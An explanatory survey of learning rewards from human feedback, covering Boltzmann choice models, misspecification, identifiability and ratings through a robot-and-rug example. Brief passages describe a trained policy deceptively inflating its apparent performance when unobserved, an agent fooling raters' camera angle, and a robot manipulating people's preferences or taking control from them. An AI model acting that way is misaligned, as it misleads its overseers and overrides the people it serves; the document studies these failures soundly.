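A robot trained to please this person will go past the open door, although the shorter way around is worth more. The paper calls this overjustification, which means giving up value to make a good impression. If the door is shut, the robot has no reason to keep off the rug, because the person will judge it the same either way. Crossing the rug unseen is an example of what the paper calls deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than it is. The paper proves that under certain conditions, training on such feedback always produces at least one of these failures.

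A learner that knows what the person saw can only partly allow for it. The choices of a person in the next room depend only on the average of the rewards for crossing and going around, so no number of choices will reveal which is worse. In other settings, the feedback is enough to tell.

Such failures also happen in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent from 2017 that learned to behave in a way that looked good only from the raters' camera angle. They also cite a 2024 study in which people rating language models favoured assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is harder to judge without outside help.

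### People who are still learning

A person can also see the whole situation and not yet know what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers. Someone who has just moved in may cross the rug once to see whether it gets marked. A learner that assumes the person's preferences are settled will then assign a probability of 0.94 to the rug not mattering.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer from such a person. They first assume only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by predicting whatever the person did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But this assumption doesn't guarantee that the observer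 can learn the rest of the reward function. Someone who has gone around the rug every day for years may think that crossing it is almost as good or that it would be a disaster.

They then assume that the person chooses by the formula, using estimates of the rewards that approach the true ones. The observer can now invert the formula. If p(a) is the share of occasions on which the person took action a, the estimated reward is, up to a constant,

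$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Suppose someone crosses the rug 70 times in 100, goes around 26 times and stands still 4 times. With beta at 1, the estimated reward for crossing is 0.99 above that for going around, which is 1.87 above that for standing still. The true differences, if the rug does not matter, are 1 and 2. The person's mistakes carry this information. The paper's bound on the observer's error is accordingly looser when some action is very rare.

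The work consists of proofs, and the observer has to know beta. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the formula does not itself model learning or exploring. Following it perfectly would require exact estimates of every option's value, which is strange for a model of imperfect people.

### How far a fitted noise level reaches

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that no universal model of human feedback is adequate. They say models must be personal, because an expert may give near-perfect demonstrations while a novice can only judge the result. Models must also be contextual, because a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and dynamic, because people learn and their energy and motivation change. Lindner and El-Assady pose 18 research questions but offer no replacement model, and they concede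 that researchers keep simple models mainly because they make learning tractable.

The point about personal models is easy to underrate because disagreement between people looks like noise. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2022 project in which people rating language models agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If all the questions were equally hard, everyone could share one reward function and pick the better answer 84% of the time. The same agreement rate would result if nobody erred and 16% of the raters wanted the opposite of what the rest wanted. Fitting beta treats the disagreement as error in both cases.

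The usual reply to such criticism is that a learner can fit beta and treat whatever the model leaves out as noise. The calibration experiments by Ghosal and colleagues support this for several biases, but *Human irrationality* (2021) seems to contradict it. In its simulations, biases reduced a robot's accuracy far more when the robot wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew about them. In one case, a short-sighted person could see only the nearer of two rewards, and the robot inferred that this reward could not be much smaller than the other. But the robot's beta was fixed at 10, so the result is evidence against assuming a high beta by default and only weak evidence about fitting it.

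Fitting beta works when errors scatter around the best choice, but it doesn't correct for near-duplicate options. If the four paths around the obstacle are equally good, the formula gives the left one a probability of one quarter at any beta. A low beta can approximate the effect of habit, but only for a limited number of trips. With beta at 0.2, five trips around the rug give a probability of 0.79 that the rug matters, close to the 0.76 that one deliberate choice should give at a beta of 1. At the same beta of 0.2, a single trip gives only 0.57, and fifty trips give more than 0.999. No beta will help a robot learn about the rug from someone judging it from the next room.

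### How much harm a wrong model does

Some mismatches are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality tolerates many, one that assumes maximum causal entropy tolerates fewer, and one that assumes perfect choice tolerates none. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions. Roughly, the Boltzmann learner still finds the best behaviour if the person takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. If the only mistake is a wrong beta, it also ranks all the other policies correctly.

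A learner can find the best behaviour but rank the others wrongly, which matters if the best one becomes unavailable. Suppose someone who does not mind the rug crosses it 60% of the time, stands still 30% and goes around 10%. A learner that can give each option any reward will correctly rate crossing highest, but it will rate standing still 1.1 above going around, when it should be 2 below. The robot behaves perfectly until something blocks the way across, and then it stands still instead of going around, with a regret of 2.

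None of the standard models is robust to wrong assumptions about how the world responds to actions or how steeply the person discounts later rewards. The furniture beside the rug is an example of the first mistake, and the short-sighted person of the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification of the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small biases in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and they check their conclusions on simulated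 and human data.

A small error in the predicted probability of a rare choice can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If someone accidentally stands still once in a thousand trips, and the learner's model of them predicts once in a million, the probabilities differ by a thousandth. With beta at 1, the learner then infers a reward for standing still that is too high by 6.9, more than twice the value of crossing a rug that does not matter. Any guarantee like Hong and Bhatia's has to exclude such cases or measure the model's error in a way that counts them as large.

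## What the model leaves unspecified

A researcher can't measure the harm of a wrong model without knowing what the right one would be. Reward-rational choice provides a formula but leaves the researcher to choose the options, the grounding and the noise level, and reasonable researchers can disagree about all of them. If the person stops the robot after one step on the rug, the probability that the rug matters is 0.12, 0.67 or 1.00, depending on the model of the off switch. If the robot finds the rug clean, the probability is 0.76 when the learner adds up the possible pasts and 0.88 when it treats states as options. If the person presses the off switch before the robot reaches the rug, the probability is 0.94 or 0.76, depending on whether the person could also have redirected the robot.

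A researcher can settle some of these disagreements by asking, for example, whether the person knew that the robot accepts corrections. Others would remain no matter how long the learner watched the person.

### Goals and mistakes

What people do depends on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including their biases and mistakes. The learner has to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone.

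Any reward function can fit. Whatever the person is supposed to want, there is a possible planner that ignores it and always produces the behaviour the learner saw. Suppose the person in the rug example always goes around. These explanations all predict that:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a robot with that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| To keep off the rug (across -1, around 2, still 0) | Picks the best option | Go around |
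| Nothing (every option is worth 0) | Goes around regardless | Anything |
| To do whatever they do (around 1, the others 0) | Picks the best option | Go around |
| To avoid whatever they do (around -1, the others 0) | Picks the worst option | Anything except go around |
| The opposite of keeping off the rug (across 1, around -2, still 0) | Picks the worst option | Cross the rug |

If the person really wants to keep off the rug and the robot adopts the opposite reward function, its regret is 3. Watching the person in other rooms doesn't help, because each explanation can also account for what the person does there. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, with no assumption about the planner, whatever the robot does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

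When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference is not enough to infer from behaviour what a person wants. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour and takes only a little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But that program also needs only a little extra code to produce the explanation in which the person wants nothing, or the one in which they want whatever they do. These explanations are therefore almost as short as any can be. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one in the planner, so its opposite is almost as short too.

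They then argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and sometimes in one person from day to day. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part. If people's brains produce behaviour by something like wanting and planning, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain the reasonable explanation.

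Simplicity would then help a little. The usual preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so 20 extra bits for the minus signs would make the reversed explanation about a million times less likely. However, the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in a language built around minimisation, the other explanation could need the extra bits instead. Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that simplicity can't be relied on to find the right reward function, but not that it will lead to a wrong one.

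### What this means for the choice formula

Reward-rational choice avoids the problem by assuming most of the planner. Requiring beta to be positive rules out a person who picks the worst option. Under this model, a person who wants nothing would choose at random, so any pattern in the choices rules out that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify what counts as choosing well and observation cannot establish them. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and hope to find something in between.

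The assumption doesn't specify which options the person considers, so the ambiguity returns. Someone who minds the rug and always considers all three trajectories crosses it 4.2% of the time, goes around 84.4% of the time and stands still 11.4% of the time. Someone who doesn't mind the rug, but on about 94% of trips doesn't notice that they could cross it, does each of these at the same rate. The formula keeps the odds between going around and standing still the same whether or not crossing is an option, so no number of demonstrations in this room can tell the two people apart.

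If the learner trusts the answers, it can tell the two people apart by asking each to compare the paths. When shown both paths, the person who minds the rug picks the one around it 95% of the time, and the other person picks it 27% of the time. Trusting the answers is also an assumption about the planner, but it is much easier to accept than assuming that people always notice every path. This is a good reason to prefer explicit choice sets when the learner can ask.

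People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Knowing how a person reasons might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may think she has the better hand and want the money, or she may think Bob has the better hand and want him to win. The call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would differ, since she would be estimating the cards in one case and reading Bob's confidence in the other. The learner would still have to know what the quantities in her reasoning stand for.

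### What stays open when the model is right

Even if people follow the choice formula, and the learner knows beta and has unlimited data, several reward functions may still fit equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones do for each kind of data.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What the learner still cannot determine |
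|---|---|
| The person's choice probabilities in every state | Bonuses that cancel out; how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Bonuses that cancel out; rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of trajectories, including single steps | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least everything left open by the noisy version, and the scale of the rewards |

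The bonuses that cancel out are known as potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

$$\gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount on future reward. The robot in effect receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. If stepping onto the rug earns 5 and stepping off costs 5, with no discounting, then crossing, going around and standing still are worth what they were before. In the tasks that Skalse and colleagues study, which go on forever with discounting, these bonuses never change which behaviour is best. They can matter in the 2020 model because its trajectories have a fixed length. If the rug does not matter, a robot that can end its trajectory on the rug would keep the bonus of 5, so it would stop there instead of collecting 3 for crossing.

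Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate shows how far apart two options are. Suppose the robot knows only that a person ranks crossing above going around and going around above standing still. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 2 and 0. If a door beyond the rug is stuck half the time, and a stuck door makes the trip worth nothing, then crossing is worth 1.5 on average under the first set of rewards and 5 under the second. Going around is worth 2, so the robot can't tell which path is better. A person with a beta of 1 would prefer crossing to going around 73% of the time under the first set and 99.97% under the second, so their choices would distinguish the two. But Skalse and colleagues point out that this extra information depends heavily on the noise having the Boltzmann form, which is one of the less secure parts of the model.

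The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. With most of the kinds of data they studied, a robot that acts in the environment where it learned will still find the best behaviour, and the main exception is error-free comparisons. Trouble starts when the robot moves. Suppose the robot's wheels mark the rug on 10% of crossings, and the person's choices show that a crossing is worth -1 on average. All of these reward functions agree:

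| Reward for a crossing that leaves no mark | Reward for a crossing that leaves a mark | Average with dry wheels (10% leave a mark) | Average with wet wheels (50% leave a mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -10 | -1 | -5 |
| -1.1 | 0 | -1 | -0.6 |
| -2 | 8 | -1 | 3 |

With dry wheels, the robot goes around under all three reward functions. With wet wheels, a robot that has learned the last one crosses, because crossing earns 3 and going around earns 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, the person's choice probabilities in the old environment put no limit on the action's average reward there. The result depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome. In this example, comparing a crossing that left a mark with one that didn't would remove the ambiguity.

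They also prove that combining two kinds of data helps whenever each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't. But within one environment, most kinds seem to leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

### A rating out of ten

A number given as a rating fits the choice model badly. Metz and colleagues, who trained on six kinds of feedback, list a choice set and a grounding function for each. For a rating, the options are the possible scores, and every score maps to the trajectory the person is rating. If ξ is that trajectory, the probability of giving it a score of v from 1 to 10 is

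$$P(v \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{v'=1}^{10} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi))} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

Every score is equally likely under every reward function, so the learner learns nothing from a rating. The inequalities for a person who never errs don't help either, because they require only that r(ξ) ≥ r(ξ), which is always true. Metz and colleagues instead require r(ξ) to equal the score, a constraint that doesn't follow from the choice model. In training, they minimise the squared difference between the score and the predicted reward.

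The paper's entry for descriptions has a worse problem. Each option combines states, actions and a number, but it maps only to the states and actions, without the number. Taken literally, a person who says that walking on the rug is worth -10 has chosen the rug over everything else they could have described, so the learner should conclude that they like walking on it. The experiments avoid this because here too the learner trains on the number.

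One repair is to treat the squared error as a probability model of its own:

$$P(v \mid r) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(v - r(\xi))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ sets how much scores vary. This still looks like a noisy choice among scores, but the person now values accuracy instead of the behaviour that follows, much as an informative speaker does. Suppose the person scores the robot's trajectory from -1 to 3, the range of rewards in the rug example, with σ at 1. A score of 0 for crossing the rug puts the probability that the rug matters at 0.98, and a score of 2 puts it at 0.02. The weakness is that people use scales differently. A polite person who minds the rug but never scores below the middle of the scale gives the crossing a 1, and the probability stays at 0.5.

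Turning ratings into comparisons corrects for polite raters, who score everything high. If the person gives crossing a 1 and going around a 3, the learner can treat this as a preference for going around, which has probability 0.78 under the model. Scores of 2 and 3 would give the same preference and the same probability, so the learner loses the size of the gap. It also needs at least two ratings to learn anything.

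One repair that keeps the choice model could extend its treatment of praise and punishment. A score of v out of 10 could ground to a lottery that gives the robot's trajectory with probability v/10 and the trajectory the person expected with probability 1 − v/10. If the robot crosses the rug when the person expected it to go around, the probability that the rug matters is 0.84 after a score of 0, 0.41 after a 5 and 0.09 after a 10. These numbers are sensible, but the model makes an extreme score the most likely one whenever the two trajectories differ in value, so it doesn't describe someone who thinks a 6 is right very well. The thresholds that Baur and colleagues use for ratings fit ordinary rating scales better, but they depart from the choice formula.

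Anyone repairing the model also has to decide what the score measures. Metz and colleagues mostly simulated ratings by sorting the total reward of a segment of behaviour into ten equally wide bins. They also explored scoring each segment by how far it fell short of what an expert would have achieved, which they consider closer to how people rate. In the rug example, the total reward for going around is 2 under both hypotheses, so an accurate rating of the total gives no evidence about which is true. The shortfall is 1 if the rug does not matter and 0 if it does, so an accurate rating of the shortfall would give such evidence.

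### What the reviewers objected to

The four reviewers of "Reward-rational implicit choice" for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, saw a version without its experiments. One compared the best formalisms to the periodic table, where arranging things correctly reveals something new, and complained that this one had revealed no new method. Another asked what researchers could now do that they couldn't do before. This reviewer thought it was inefficient to translate many kinds of feedback, such as instructions, into the framework, and suggested that researchers may have kept separate methods because each kind needs its own. A third objected that the framework ignored how hard feedback is to give, since driving is easier to demonstrate than flying a helicopter.

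The published paper addresses some of this in its appendices, which contain the experiments on meta-choice and on choosing between demonstrations and comparisons. The reviewer who had asked for a new method then recommended acceptance. Meta-choice is new and came out of writing the model down, so the reviewer's objection no longer holds.

The objection about cost still stands, because Jeon and colleagues mention costs and the person's effort but don't include them in a formula. Adding effort to the model introduces another unknown that the learner can mistake for a preference. Suppose the robot heads across the rug, and the person finds the crossing and the effort of redirecting it equally bad, each equivalent to losing 3 units of reward. They let it cross half the time, as would someone who doesn't care which way it goes and finds redirecting it effortless. If the learner ignores effort,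 seeing the person let the robot cross lowers its probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.06. If it knows the effort is 3, the probability falls only to 0.34.

The objection about efficiency has also held up, because recent systems that learn from many signals keep some parts of the formula and replace others with parts that take less computation. Metz and colleagues, for instance, use random behaviour as the only alternative to a demonstration. One reviewer asked how well the choice formula fits people and whether some kinds of feedback don't fit the framework. The published paper gives no example of feedback that doesn't fit, though a rating would have been a good one.

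### Whose reward, and when

The model covers one person, whose reward function stays the same while the learner gathers evidence. Jeon and colleagues note that most systems affect several people, and that combining their preferences ethically is an open problem. They also distinguish what a system's users want from what its designers want. Letting users reshape the reward may suit a home robot, but the designers of a self-driving car may need to fix some constraints in advance.

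A learner that treats a household as one person can make the robot act badly for the household. Suppose one housemate cares about the rug and goes around it ten times, and the other doesn't care and crosses it ten times. Each trip around multiplies the odds that the rug matters by about 3.3, but each crossing divides them by about 17. The learner becomes almost certain that the rug doesn't matter, so the robot crosses. If the two housemates' rewards count equally, crossing is worth 1 on average and going around is worth 2, so the robot should have gone around. A learner with a separate reward function for each housemate would get this right, but it would need a common unit for adding their rewards, which can't be inferred from choices alone.

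Preferences also change. If someone crosses the rug five times and then starts to prefer going around it, the learner needs to see twelve trips around it before the robot stops crossing. Giving old evidence less weight would speed this up, but the learner would also forget things that are still true, and the model doesn't specify how fast to forget.

A robot may cause the change in preferences itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the sales that they like the products. In the rug example, the best outcome is worth 2 to someone who minds the rug and 3 to someone who doesn't, so a robot that scores itself by the person's latest preferences gains by talking them out of minding. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect this by keeping the original reward function fixed and checking whether the person now acts against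 it. Even then, a robot that is sure it knows what an irrational person wants has a reason to take control away from them. A robot with a fixed reward function would also treat every sincere change of mind as a mistake.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would agree on. They also doubt that a single scale can represent values that people cannot weigh against each other. Suppose someone is torn between saving time by crossing their grandmother's rug and protecting it by going around, and picks each path half the time. The formula treats the two paths as equally good, so an extra unit of reward for crossing should raise the share of crossings to 73%. If the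 person is still torn and crosses only half the time, no reward function fits their choices. This objection applies to every method that learns a reward function, including those with a better model of choice.

### A recipe for likelihoods

Jeon and colleagues describe their model as a recipe for interpreting behaviour, so users can defend it without claiming that people compute exponentials when they choose. Interpreting a new kind of signal requires its probability under each reward function, which the recipe provides.

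The paper's own example is credit assignment, a kind of feedback in which the person sees a trajectory and picks the best stretch of a given length. The choice set is every stretch of that length, and the grounding function maps each to itself. Take the four-step crossing from the off-switch comparison, where each step on the rug subtracts 2 from the reward if the rug matters and reaching the goal adds 3. If the person picks the last two steps as the best pair, the probability that the rug matters rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, because that pair contains the goal and the person would usually pick it even if the rug didn't matter. If the robot instead asks for the worst pair and the person picks the two steps on the rug, the probability rises to 0.64. A designer can use this calculation to choose which question to ask before building the interface.

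If users may adjust the options and the grounding until the answer looks sensible, the fact that the model can express nine kinds of feedback is no evidence that people choose in this way. Evidence has to come from predictions that follow once users have fixed the options and the grounding, such as how a third option changes the odds between the other two. The recipe does make some mistakes easy to find before collecting any data. For example, the formula for ratings gives every score a probability of one tenth, which shows that the grounding is wrong.
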